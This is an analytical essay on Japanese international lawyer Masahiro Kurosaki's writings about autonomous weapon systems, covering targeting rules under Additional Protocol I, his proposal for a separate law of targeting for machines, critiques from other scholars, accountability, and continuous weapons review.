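# Masahiro Kurosaki on international law and autonomous weapons

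## Who Masahiro Kurosaki is and the targeting rules he works with

Masahiro Kurosaki (黒﨑将広) is a Japanese scholar of international law. He taught from 2008 to 2026 at the National Defense Academy of Japan, which educates the country's future military officers, and is now a professor at the Tohoku University School of Law. Much of his work concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how the parties to a war may fight. His work on IHL includes writing on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

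In October 2022, in *科学技術・イノベーションと国際安全保障法制* (roughly, "Science, technology, innovation and the law of international security"), Kurosaki stated the main legal question about these weapons. Can a machine judge for itself, at least as well as a human, whether a target is a military objective and whether the harm to civilians around it would be excessive? A related practical question is how a state could find this out before the weapon reaches a battlefield.

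Kurosaki does not treat autonomy as unlawful in itself. Many armed forces already use homing missiles that need no guidance after launch, and he points out that international law has not banned them. He reads the dispute over a total ban as mainly about "fully autonomous" weapons, where no human takes part in the decision to attack.

### Career and closeness to government

After a doctoral course at the University of Tokyo, Kurosaki joined the Academy. He was a lecturer there until 2011, an associate professor until 2022 and a full professor until he left in 2026, according to his author page on Lawfare, an American national-security law site. His own web page, written while he was still at the Academy, also lists visiting fellowships at Leiden Law School and the United States Naval War College.

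He chairs a study group on international law at Japan's Ministry of Defense, under the division that handles operational policy. He has given expert testimony to a committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and has sat on several government councils. He has occasionally represented Japan as a legal adviser in negotiations on human rights and humanitarian law. Neither profile lists the UN talks on autonomous weapons among those negotiations, but he followed the talks as a researcher, studying what states said and exchanging views with Japanese diplomats.

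All this makes him something of an insider, but his articles express his own views, not the ministry's. The final report on his main research grant in this area carries a standard notice that such research is not done at the government's request and that the opinions are the researcher's alone.

### The grant and the writings

That grant ran from April 2018 to March 2022 with a budget of ¥4.16 million, according to its entry, *The Contemporary Significance of State Responsibility in Ensuring Compliance*, in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research funding. It funded research on state responsibility, the body of rules on what follows when a state breaks international law. Kurosaki wanted to know how those rules could help make the parties to a war obey IHL, with cyber operations and autonomous weapons as his test cases.

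In the final report, *国際人道法の履行確保における国家責任の現代的意義*, Kurosaki (2022) gave a scholarly reason and a practical one for focusing on states rather than individuals. The scholarly reason is that international criminal courts had produced an enormous literature on the guilt of individuals, while work on the responsibility of states was scarce and dealt mostly with compensation after past wars. The older law also focused on compensation, which a state that broke the rules owed to its enemy under the 1907 Hague Convention. Lawyers came to see such a breach as a wrong against the international community as a whole only from the 1990s.

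The practical reason is that if an autonomous weapon picks its own target and hits a bus, prosecutors may struggle to find a commander or programmer they can fairly blame. The state that built and fielded the weapon still has its own duties, including duties to exercise due diligence and to review new weapons. Kurosaki describes the growing interest in those duties as a trend among other scholars, but he also says the core of his own project is the problem behind that trend, which is how to develop the law on states when it is difficult to hold a human responsible.

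Kurosaki has written few works on autonomous weapons. The first, *Toward the Special Computer Law of Targeting*, proposes a separate law of targeting for machines. It began as a 2018 talk at the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of land warfare at the US military academy at West Point. A preprint went online in January 2019, and Oxford University Press published the finished chapter in 2020 in a volume edited by Claus Kreß and Robert Lawless.

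Kurosaki also published an eleven-page chapter in Japanese in 2020, whose title translates as "The autonomy of weapon systems and the duty of 'constant care'". Its subtitle refers to weapons review and the possibility of criminal responsibility. The chapter grew partly out of two talks in 2019. One, at a UN workshop in New York, was on legal accountability for the military use of AI, and the other, in Edinburgh, was on the liability of engineers and technology companies.

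The textbook *防衛実務国際法* (Kurosaki, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2021) followed in February 2021. Its 813 pages cover the law of armed conflict and international security for people who work in defence and diplomacy, and its English title includes the phrase "A Practitioners' Manual". The last of the four works is an article Kurosaki wrote in October 2022 for the magazine of the Operations Research Society of Japan. It explains the rules on attack starting from the basics, perhaps because most of its readers were presumably not lawyers.

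He has worked with engineers too. *Kurosaki Masahiro*, the Japanese National Institute of Informatics' list of his grant-funded work, includes a 2021 talk to the Robotics Society of Japan, with four co-authors, on operating rules that would keep sentry robots within IHL.

Kurosaki seems to have turned to other subjects after 2022. The institute's list has no item on military AI from 2023 onwards, and the later entries all concern cyber operations. The list covers only work done under grants, so he may have written about military AI elsewhere, but his other public work also suggests a change of focus. In March 2025 he was an expert witness on Japan's active cyber defence bill, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) reports. He has also written about Taiwan. *Reformulating Taiwan's Statehood Claim* (Kurosaki, 2023) dealt with the island's legal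 status. *Could Divided-State Status Support Japan's Direct Defense of Taiwan?* (Kurosaki, 2026), published in August 2026, concluded that Japan would struggle to find a solid legal basis for defending Taiwan directly, as opposed to defending American forces that came to its aid. The 2022 article is therefore the latest full statement of his views on autonomous weapons found so far, and it predates most of the recent progress in AI.

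### Distinction

The targeting rules Kurosaki works with come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rest of this section follows his account of the law in the 2022 article.

The rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell military objectives from everything else and attack only those objectives (Articles 48 and 52). Kurosaki writes more about this rule than about any other, mostly to show why it can't be satisfied by sorting by appearance, which image recognition does well.

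A uniform is good evidence that someone is a combatant, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they are not. Under Article 44, a fighter in ordinary local clothes can still count as a combatant if the nature of the fighting makes it impossible to stand out from civilians. The fighter must carry arms openly during the engagement and while visible to the enemy during the deployment before it. Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone, including a combatant, who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers soldiers who clearly show an intention to surrender and those left defenceless by wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Kurosaki remarks that judging this calmly on a battlefield is extremely hard even for humans.

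Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)) and regain it when they stop. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as taking a direct part, and when it begins and ends. Kurosaki knows this area of law well, having translated into Japanese the guidance on it from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of IHL.

Under the test for objects in Article 52(2), the object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and attacking it must bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks can fail this test while a private warehouse passes it, and either result may change from one day to the next.

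Kurosaki also describes a rule that a person or thing whose status is in doubt must not be treated as a military objective. Article 52(3), which he quotes in a footnote, is a little narrower for objects. Its presumption covers only things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools, so it would protect a house that might hold a command post but would do little for a building that looks like an arsenal. Under either version, the attacker has to notice the doubt, which is a different skill from classifying what a camera sees.

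### Proportionality, precautions and the reasonable commander

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The proportionality test in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the treaty provides no unit for measuring either and no rule for weighing one against the other.

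Article 57 adds the duty to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to respect the rules of distinction and proportionality, and they must take "constant care" to spare civilians. Kurosaki treats this duty mainly as support for those two rules, though constant care plays a larger role in his argument about reviewing weapons after they enter service.

Kurosaki writes that the targeting rules presuppose a human being with a certain ability to perceive and assess a situation. He identifies that person as the "reasonable military commander", someone well placed to obtain the information available at the time. For this standard he cites paragraph 58 of the 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried over the siege of Sarajevo. A court applying the standard cannot convict a commander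 on facts that only came to light afterwards, but the commander cannot plead ignorance of what a reasonable officer would have found out.

Whether a strike is proportionate can change within a day, as an invented example (not one of Kurosaki's) shows. An army wants to destroy an ammunition depot holding 3,000 artillery shells, which the enemy needs for an offensive in three days. Twelve houses are within range of the blast. At eleven in the morning, most residents are at work or school, and the planners expect the strike to kill two civilians. A reasonable commander could judge that two deaths are not excessive compared with the advantage of destroying 3,000 shells just before an offensive. The strike is then lawful, assuming the planners have taken the feasible precautions.

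By nine in the evening the families are home, and trucks have moved 2,900 of the shells to the front. The planners now expect the strike to kill forty people, and it would destroy only 100 shells. It is hard to imagine a reasonable commander calling that proportionate, so the strike has become unlawful even though the depot's location and the bomb have not changed.

If all the shells had stayed and only the families had come back, competent commanders might disagree in good faith about whether forty deaths would be excessive for destroying 3,000 shells. The duty to take precautions would probably settle the question, because the offensive is still more than two days off and the army could wait until eleven the next morning. If instead the trucks had taken every shell and the enemy had no further use for the site, blowing up the empty shed would bring no definite military advantage. The depot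 would no longer be a military objective, so the proportionality test would never come up.

Hindsight does not change any of these answers. If twenty people turned out to have been sheltering in a cellar during the morning strike, their deaths alone would not make the strike unlawful, as long as nothing the commander knew or should have found out indicated that they were there.

A machine making this decision alone would need information about the school hours, the trucks, the date of the offensive and how much the shells mattered to the offensive. No sensor on the weapon can detect the last two. Engineers seem able to estimate the civilian side of the comparison, at least roughly, but the military side depends on a plan that is held at headquarters and may change while the weapon is in the air.

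### Weapons review

The last rule, Article 36, applies long before any attack. When a state that is party to the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". This process is called weapons review. Kurosaki regards it as a landmark because it applies international law to weapons research in peacetime.

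The reviewers can assess most weapons by testing the weapon itself, for example whether a shell lands where the gunner aims it. They can leave the commander who fires it to consider the depot, the houses and the time of day. They cannot do this with a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would be making the commander's decision. They would have to establish in advance that it can tell the morning strike from the evening one, in places and situations that nobody has yet described to them.

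## The 2020 proposal for a separate law of targeting for machines

If a weapon would make the commander's decision, states can forbid the weapon or change the law to fit it. Kurosaki explored changing the law in *Toward the Special Computer Law of Targeting*, and he summarized the chapter in footnote 10 of his 2022 article. He wrote there that IHL has had a human-centred structure, and that lawyers should rebuild it and look for a distinct body of law that makes the most of technology's capacity to comply.

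In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen quoted five passages from the chapter, which was still in press. The account below is based on those passages and the footnote, not on the chapter's full text. They include Kurosaki's conclusion and several of his reasons, but no list of the new rules and nothing about who would be responsible for a machine's mistake.

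### Why the human commander might be optional

Kurosaki's central claim is that IHL did not have to be built around human decision-makers. He calls this focus the "human-centered paradigm" and puts it down to "the history of LOAC" (the law of armed conflict, another name for IHL). Presumably he means that the drafters of the targeting rules had human commanders in mind because only humans could decide on an attack, and that protecting civilians does not in itself require a human to decide. He thinks lawyers should explore an alternative that suits changing times.

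Kurosaki applies the idea to the proportionality test, which is probably the hardest case for it. A machine can learn to recognise a tank from examples, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder to learn. Kurosaki accepts that the test developed through the reasonable-commander standard. But he argues that it is not "intrinsically tied to" commanders' judgement, or at least not limited to it, and that new legal standards could adapt it to the characteristics of fully autonomous weapons.

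The case law gives him some support. In the Galić judgment, the UN tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. That wording does not depend on rank. The judges wrote "person", but in 2003 they had no reason to consider anything else, which is roughly Kurosaki's point.

His most practical argument is that an army can expose a machine to destruction and so create more chances to save civilians, whereas IHL, he writes, cannot strictly demand that soldiers sacrifice their own lives to protect them. Suppose soldiers take fire from a house and cannot tell whether a family is inside. Sending someone to look may be suicidal, so they may have to decide without knowing. The army could send a robot instead and would lose only the robot if the enemy destroyed it.

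This is a good argument for unmanned weapons, but less clearly one for autonomous weapons, since a soldier steering the robot from a safe distance is not at risk either. Autonomy helps only when the enemy jams the radio link or events move too fast for the operator. Kurosaki's own example of a first step towards the law he has in mind also involves remotely operated robots. In footnote 10 he cites a project at the National Defense Academy, led by Teppei Tsujita, that was developing a situational-awareness system for them.

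Kurosaki also appeals to the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and protects people under principles drawn from custom, humanity and the public conscience where no treaty covers a case. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite the clause. Kurosaki replies that its humanitarian purpose is to protect "the inhabitants and belligerents", "no more and no less", and Jensen takes him to mean that the clause supports these weapons if they reduce harm to civilians. This argument addresses the principle of humanity but not obviously the public conscience, because people might find killing by machine abhorrent even if it killed fewer civilians.

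The word "special" in the title probably has its legal sense, describing a rule that displaces the general law on a particular subject. If so, Kurosaki's computer law would govern machine decisions while the existing rules continued to govern human ones. It would presumably still bind states and people. In the 2022 article, he points out that an autonomous weapon is a means used by a party to a war, not a party itself.

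### What follows if he is right

On Kurosaki's premise, the proportionality test concerns the quality of the decision, regardless of who makes it. A machine would therefore be an acceptable decision-maker if it could tell the morning strike on the ammunition depot from the evening one as reliably as a competent officer. The rest of this discussion of the premise goes beyond the passages Jensen quotes but seems to follow from them.

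A separate law could require machines to perform better than people. Jensen says the standard should be the "best application possible" and not the "best application humanly possible". An officer who misreads a blurred image at the end of a twenty-hour shift may still have acted reasonably. A machine does not get tired and may have better sensors, so the same mistake could be unlawful for the machine even if it was lawful for the officer. This stricter standard is probably the best reason for having a separate law.

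The premise would also make the use of human soldiers harder to justify. Article 57 already requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when they choose weapons and tactics. An army whose machines had a much better record than its infantry would have to explain why it had sent infantry.

It is hard to define a good decision for a machine. In clear cases, reviewers could give it a thousand scenarios on which competent officers agree and count its mistakes. But where officers disagree, as they might over forty deaths for 3,000 shells, there is no agreed answer to mark the machine against. Reviewers could accept any choice that some reasonable commander might have made, but then the standard would still be a human one and the computer law would not be very separate. Alternatively, a state could write down how many deaths a given advantage justifies, which would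 give the machine a clear rule but replace judgement with a fixed scale.

### Jensen, Kurosaki and the ICRC

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the existing rules already require human judgement. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it said that distinction, proportionality and precautions call for "context-specific judgements" by those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. On this view, armed forces may use AI in attacks, but they must design and use it so that combatants can make those judgements. The ICRC also argues, on ethical grounds, that decisions to use force should retain human agency and intention.

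Jensen quotes this position and answers it with Kurosaki's sentence about the history of LOAC. He then surveys what governments have said. Greece and Germany supported some degree of human control over selecting and attacking targets. The United Kingdom thought direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable. Paul Ney, then the top lawyer at the US Department of Defense, said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney accepted that human control can be a useful means of following the rules, but he did not think it should be an end in itself.

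Jensen concludes from this disagreement that the law does not currently require a human decision. He reached the same conclusion in a companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (Jensen, 2020), on the ground that states had not come to a consensus. He also urged states to keep developing these weapons, because the weapons might comply with the law better than people do.

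The argument from consensus works against the claim that states have recently agreed on a new rule requiring human control, but it is weaker against the ICRC's claim, which is about the meaning of rules that states accepted in 1977. If states disagree about what those rules mean, they also have not agreed that a machine may apply them.

Kurosaki also supports Jensen only in part. He seems to concede much of what the ICRC says about current law when he calls the existing paradigm human-centred, and again in his 2022 account of the targeting rules. He differs from the ICRC on whether the law should stay that way. Jensen needs a stronger claim, that the law already permits machine judgement. He gets more support from the passage on proportionality, where Kurosaki says the test itself is not tied to commanders, than from the one on history. But Kurosaki says only that the test "could be subject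 to adaptation", which suggests that somebody still has to adapt it.

### Article 57 step by step

Jensen's own contribution is to check each paragraph of Article 57 for any requirement that an autonomous weapon could not legally meet. The duty of constant care comes first and covers all military operations, so even a driverless supply truck must not run over civilians. Commanders must ensure that such a system can operate with that care.

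The next paragraph of the article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some critics read these words as requiring a human at the moment of attack. Jensen concludes from the negotiating history that they cover every level of command. The Swiss delegation complained that the wording might burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to higher ranks, but a very large majority of delegations wanted a single provision for everyone.

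He supports this reading with an example from Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on autonomous weapons. An F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather and cannot see it properly. The pilot relies on the briefing, on the aircraft's computer to time the release, and on the bomb's guidance system. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law. Pilots regularly fly such missions, and nobody thinks this unlawful in itself. Ekelhof concludes that human control in modern targeting is spread across an organisation.

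Ekelhof's example shows that the person who releases the bomb does not have to make the legal judgement, but it does not show that nobody has to. A targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed the target. With a fully autonomous weapon, the planners may not know what the target will be.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. Jensen notes that this has never been possible once a shell is in flight, and he quotes two defence researchers, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back at least to the catapult. He says an autonomous weapon must be able to call off an attack, whether the new information comes from outside or from its own sensors. Unlike a shell, a weapon circling above the depot might detect the families coming home and turn away.

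Finally, where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Jensen thinks this rule is a strong reason to use autonomous weapons, since they can wait over an area and gather information longer than a person could. He supports this by citing Kurosaki's point about risk.

The most serious objection in Jensen's article comes from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist he quotes, who wrote in 2019 that the targeting rules may be vague by design. The vagueness leaves room for context and expert judgement and lets people contest a commander's decision later. A system that learns from labelled examples needs precise labels, and for proportionality those labels "almost cannot exist". Language models have since weakened this objection, because they can apply a loosely worded standard without a label for every case. People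 would still have to check the models' answers, which requires some agreement about what the right answers are.

Jensen treats such difficulties as limits of technology, not as legal obstacles. He concludes that Article 57 does not rule out an autonomous weapon if a rigorous weapons review has shown that the weapon can do what the article requires. His position therefore relies almost entirely on the review.

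Jensen's conclusion also leaves little room for Kurosaki's separate law. He agrees with other scholars that most targeting rules are technology-neutral, meaning they apply in the same way to bows, bombers and robots. If so, machines can follow the existing rules. Kurosaki could answer that a technology-neutral rule may still depend on who makes the decision, since weapons like the bow were never expected to judge whether a death was excessive.

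### Is the machine deciding anything?

A post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog offers a simpler answer, which would make Kurosaki's proposal unnecessary. It argues that autonomous weapon systems are, "at least at present", weapons, so the reasonable-commander standard applies to the human who decides to deploy one, not to the machine. On this view, programmers do not have to foresee every situation that might arise in war. The commander must use the weapon lawfully given what is known when it is deployed.

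This works well for a weapon with a narrow task and a short flight, but it gets harder the longer the weapon stays out. Israel's Harpy NG, which Jensen mentions, hovers for up to nine hours over an area that a human has chosen and attacks enemy radars. Ten hours separated the lawful strike on the depot from the unlawful one. A commander can probably still take responsibility for the Harpy's attacks, because radars are military equipment and often stand away from houses. But if a weapon searches a city for many kinds of target for a week, the commander cannot, at launch, properly assess the proportionality of each attack. Either the machine makes that assessment or nobody does, and those are the cases in which Kurosaki's question matters.

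### Discretion, quantities and the imperfect human

Jensen is the only one of these writers known to discuss Kurosaki's chapter. The others wrote about machine judgement in general, but their work is relevant to Kurosaki's argument.

Many critics believe that computers cannot exercise the human-level judgement needed to separate lawful from unlawful targets, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Better machines could overcome that objection. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti raised a different one in a 2016 chapter, "The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare". Under administrative law, officials with power over people must consider each case and may not settle it in advance by a rigid rule. Lieblich and Benvenisti treat a state's use of force against individuals as a similar kind of power. They argue that because programming fixes the machine's choices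 beforehand, the state has in effect decided before it knows anything about the people it will kill, and so fails in this duty however well the machine performs.

This directly denies Kurosaki's premise, because it makes how a state reaches its decision part of what the law demands. It seems strongest on the military side of the comparison, where the weapon depends on headquarters for the value of a target. A value that an officer entered last week may be out of date, but if headquarters keeps updating it, a human is arguably taking part in the decision again.

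The objection is weaker where it relies on a duty borrowed from administrative law. Article 57 does not mention such a duty, and commanders have always fixed some decisions in advance, for instance by laying a minefield. It is also debatable whether a state at war owes people on the other side the individual consideration that a benefits office owes a claimant. Kurosaki cited Lieblich and Benvenisti in 2022, but only for their remark that the debate between optimists and pessimists about technology had reached a stalemate.

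Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argued in 2025 that proportionality cannot be reduced to quantities. This is a strong objection to any computer law that sets a fixed scale of acceptable deaths. A machine can estimate that a strike will kill between two and five people, but deciding whether those deaths are "excessive" requires a view about what would justify them, which no amount of data can supply. Kurosaki's idea could meet this objection if the new standards did not depend on numbers. They would then require another test of whether a machine had judged well, and the obvious one is comparison with good human commanders.

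Kevin Jon Heller (2023) supports Kurosaki's side in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that critics compare the machine with an idealised human. Some of the critics he answers argue that a combatant who decides to kill must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, which a machine cannot do. Kurosaki, by contrast, counts it as an advantage that the machine has no life to lose. He cites an earlier article that Heller co-wrote as evidence that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL better than people in some situations.

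Heller's argument lowers the standard a machine has to meet, and it seems right to base that standard on how real soldiers behave. But the argument does not show that any particular machine meets it. Marta Bo (2025), a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, rejects the "humans vs. AWS" narrative altogether. One reason to be wary of that narrative is that armies seldom choose between a lone soldier and a lone robot. Ekelhof's pilot had an organisation checking the target, so a fair test would compare that organisation with and without the autonomous weapon.

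Craig Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality: The Need for Regulation*, shares Kurosaki's interest in changing IHL itself. He complains that scholars have focused on whether these weapons can comply with existing law, and on new weapons treaties, and have paid too little attention to why and how IHL might need to adapt. But he wants the law to change so that it constrains the weapons. Kurosaki's historical argument cannot settle which of them is right, because if human-centred law is a product of history, states are free either to replace it or to write the human commander into it explicitly.

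## Human control and weapons review in his 2022 article

By 2022 Kurosaki had turned from the law that machines ought to follow to the more practical problem of how a state could know that a machine will follow the law. He now mentioned the separate computer law only in a footnote. His October 2022 article was the legal introduction to a magazine feature on robot systems for complying with IHL. The other contributors, nearly all colleagues from the Academy, wrote about detecting metal with terahertz waves, searching people with a remote-controlled arm and running a mobile checkpoint in a crowd.

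Some governments had objected that it was too early to regulate weapons nobody could yet define. Kurosaki writes that the issue came back in 2021, when a panel of UN experts reported to the Security Council on the war in Libya. The panel described the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, as a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Kurosaki treats this as evidence of actual use, which goes slightly further than the description supports, because a drone that can attack without a link may still have had an operator when it was used. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign against these weapons, still qualifies the example with "reportedly" in its briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

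After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, reports of suspected Russian use of AI weapons appeared daily. Kurosaki is right to call these suspicions, because Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington concluded, in a commentary Kurosaki cites, that Russia had probably not used any.

The dispute over a ban is mainly about fully autonomous weapons, so it presumably leaves out the Bayraktar TB2, the Turkish drone that became famous in Ukraine. Kurosaki points out that an autonomous weapon is a means of war and not a party to it. This matters for responsibility because a state or an armed group is always behind its use.

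### The case for a ban and the case against

According to Kurosaki, advocates of a ban say that nobody can expect these weapons to obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which depend on changing circumstances. He adds that better software would not be enough, because the weapon also needs sensors that can detect the relevant facts, and engineers have to make the sensors and software work as one system.

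Kurosaki therefore argues that unless engineers can guarantee that the whole system judges situations as well as a reasonable commander, with adequate predictability and reliability, nobody can rule out that using it would break the law. He first says this while explaining the advocates' case, but he later returns to it in his own voice, so it seems fair to treat it as his view.

Kurosaki does not define "reliable" or "predictable". Roughly, a system is reliable if it seldom goes wrong, and predictable if people can tell beforehand what it will do. A weapon that mistakes one bus in a thousand for a troop carrier may be fairly reliable. But if nobody can tell which kind of bus it will misidentify, it is not very predictable, and a commander cannot keep it away from the roads where it would fail.

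Kurosaki bases his account of the other camp partly on Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, a lawyer and a roboticist at West Point, who published *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* with the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2022. They think the campaign for a ban rests on "erroneous assumptions and speculations" that ignore how armed forces operate. They also think that the law already prohibits autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and that it is a war crime to use one knowing that it cannot reliably be aimed at lawful targets. Kurosaki concludes that a state that intends to obey the law, and its commanders, would be unlikely to authorise such a weapon.

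His other main source for this camp is *Out of the Loop* (2013), by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College. They argued that humans would still make the judgements the law requires but would make some of them earlier. For instance, an officer could decide that in intense fighting one civilian death is generally acceptable to destroy one enemy tank, and program the weapon never to exceed that limit. If tanks later became less important, the commander would either change the limit or not use the weapon.

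Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after someone last set its limits. They made an exception for dramatic improvements in AI, after which machines might make such judgements themselves. Kurosaki takes up that exception, asking whether a machine could make the judgement itself rather than carry out one that a human made by setting limits in advance.

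Opponents of a ban also argue that humans make bad mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. As Schmitt and Thurnher recount, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Kurosaki reports the general argument with some sympathy, but concludes only that machines might one day protect civilians better than people do. The Vincennes incident is good evidence that people under stress can ignore a correct reading, but it offers little evidence about machine judgement, since the computers only had to measure altitude.

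### Who answers for an unlawful attack

The advocates also worry about an accountability gap, because there may be nobody to hold responsible if a machine decides to attack and the attack is unlawful. In Kurosaki's summary, the opponents reply that the harm comes from the weapon mounted on the platform rather than from autonomy itself, and that the human who decides what to mount and whether to use it is responsible for the result. Kurosaki does not say which position he accepts.

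The reply works well when a commander is reckless. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an operator sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two are mixed. The operator has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has any superior who ordered it.

Criminal responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has been careful. Suppose a weapon passes every test and a colonel uses it exactly as the manual instructs, but it destroys a bus because of an undiscovered fault. The colonel neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the weapon was unreliable, and the engineers did not design it to commit a crime, so probably nobody is guilty of anything. A careful pilot who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is probably not guilty of a war crime either. This gap therefore existed before autonomous weapons, though they could make it much more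 common.

*AI Manual Workshop*, by the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, describes an April 2026 workshop where a panel debated but did not settle who is responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons. Mun-eon Park said that the doctrine of command responsibility assumes human subordinates, and suggested insurance and compensation for victims where prosecutors cannot prove a crime. Drexx Laggui argued that even if a weapon killed civilians within milliseconds, investigators could still trace responsibility through its training data, test results and logs, and through the decisions to buy and deploy it. The workshop contributed to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which Schmitt now co-leads and which is expected to take until at least 2027.

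The answer that best fits Kurosaki's research on state responsibility is that the state may owe reparation even if no individual is guilty of a crime, though he does not make this argument in the 2022 article. This would let the victims of the bus attack claim against the state, but it would not satisfy people who think somebody should go to prison.

### What the diagnosis leaves out

Kurosaki thinks the debate is stuck between pessimists and optimists about technology, and that it has come down to whether one accepts the potential of autonomous weapons.

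This is a fair description of the argument about compliance. The two sides disagree about whether machines will ever interpret a battlefield well enough, and neither can prove its prediction in the abstract. But Lieblich and Benvenisti's objection about discretion does not depend on such a prediction. It would apply even to a perfect machine, as would part of the concern about accountability.

Kurosaki sees the disagreement as one about what machines can do, so he turns next to how their abilities should be checked. He writes that if autonomous weapons come close to the commander's standard, the states that use them will have to keep verifying and improving them, in peacetime as well as in war.

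### Human control and the ethical objection

Human control has a modest place in the article. Kurosaki's term for it is 人間の関与, literally "human involvement", and he mentions it mainly as one of the points on which the UN talks had made no progress. He never argues that a human must take part for its own sake. His concern is whether the attack complies with the law, and human control is useful to the extent that it helps ensure this.

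On this view, how much human control a weapon needs depends on what it can do. If it cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, a human has to make that distinction or keep the weapon away from soldiers who might surrender. If it can do this at least as well as a good officer, the legal reason for putting the officer in charge is much weaker. Kurosaki does not say this explicitly, but it seems to follow from his condition.

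One merit of this approach is that human involvement counts only if it is useful. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people in Gaza as targets. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each name, often checking only that the target was male, and one of them described the role as a rubber stamp. A person approved each target, but this kind of human control can have done little to make the strikes lawful. Human Rights Watch also wants more than a person's approval, and calls for "meaningful human control" at a speed and scale that users can mentally cope with.

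Kurosaki addresses the ethical objection only in a footnote. He writes that, apart from compliance, leaving decisions about life and death entirely to machines is a problem because it amounts to taking the humanity out of war. He attributes this concern to the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

Someone who decides to kill can understand that the target is a person, can hesitate, and has to live with the decision afterwards. As far as anyone knows, a machine does none of this. It matches sensor data to a description and fires. Some people therefore think that being killed by a machine wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

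The objection is especially strong for soldiers, because IHL does little to protect them until they surrender or are otherwise out of the fight. A sniper who sees an enemy conscript washing in a river may lawfully shoot, but may decide not to. The law does not require that mercy, so a machine that fully complied with it could shoot every time.

One reply is that some air-defence missiles and loitering munitions already attack without human involvement once someone has activated them, as Nasu and Korpela point out. The law permits these weapons even though they cannot make ethical choices. That does not show the law was right to permit them, and air-defence missiles mostly hit aircraft and other missiles. The other reply comes from Kurosaki himself, who says that if protecting the victims of war is "one aspect" of making war more humane, machines could contribute to that by obeying the law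 better than people do.

His reply has weight, because most parents would probably rather have a living child than a guarantee that a human made the decision to kill. But the phrase "one aspect" implies that there are others, which he does not discuss. A more reliable machine would kill fewer people by mistake, but it would still be a machine choosing whom to kill, which is the ethical objection. His approach sets that objection aside without answering it. This is reasonable in an article about existing law, but it would be less so in an argument about what the law should become, since states could ban these weapons on ethical grounds alone.

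### Review that continues after fielding

The article's main proposal concerns weapons review. Kurosaki points out that Article 36 requires a state to review a new weapon before adopting it, but not again once the weapon is in service. This is usually enough for a rifle, because it works much the same from year to year.

Kurosaki writes that if states want a system that depends on machine learning to comply better with the law, they will constantly have to collect data on how it performed in the field, analyze that data and make corrections. Every correction may change how the weapon behaves. States will also have to deal with biased data, insecure communications and enemy attacks on the sensors.

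In a hypothetical case, reviewers approve a drone that attacks military trucks after tests in which it wrongly picked out one civilian truck in a thousand. The enemy then starts moving ammunition in bread vans. Engineers retrain the drone on footage from the front, and it now finds most of the ammunition, but it also picks out one in twenty of the vans carrying only bread. The airframe, warhead and name are unchanged, but the drone no longer follows the pattern of decisions that the reviewers approved.

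The drone could also become more dangerous without any change to its software. If it were used in a country where farmers drive old army trucks, the original test results would be of very little use.

Kurosaki therefore wants review to cover the weapon's "entire life cycle", a phrase he takes from a proposal that Japan and five other states made in March 2022. He admits that such a broad and continuing duty is not easy to derive from Article 36, and suggests basing it on other provisions of the Protocol or on the development of customary law.

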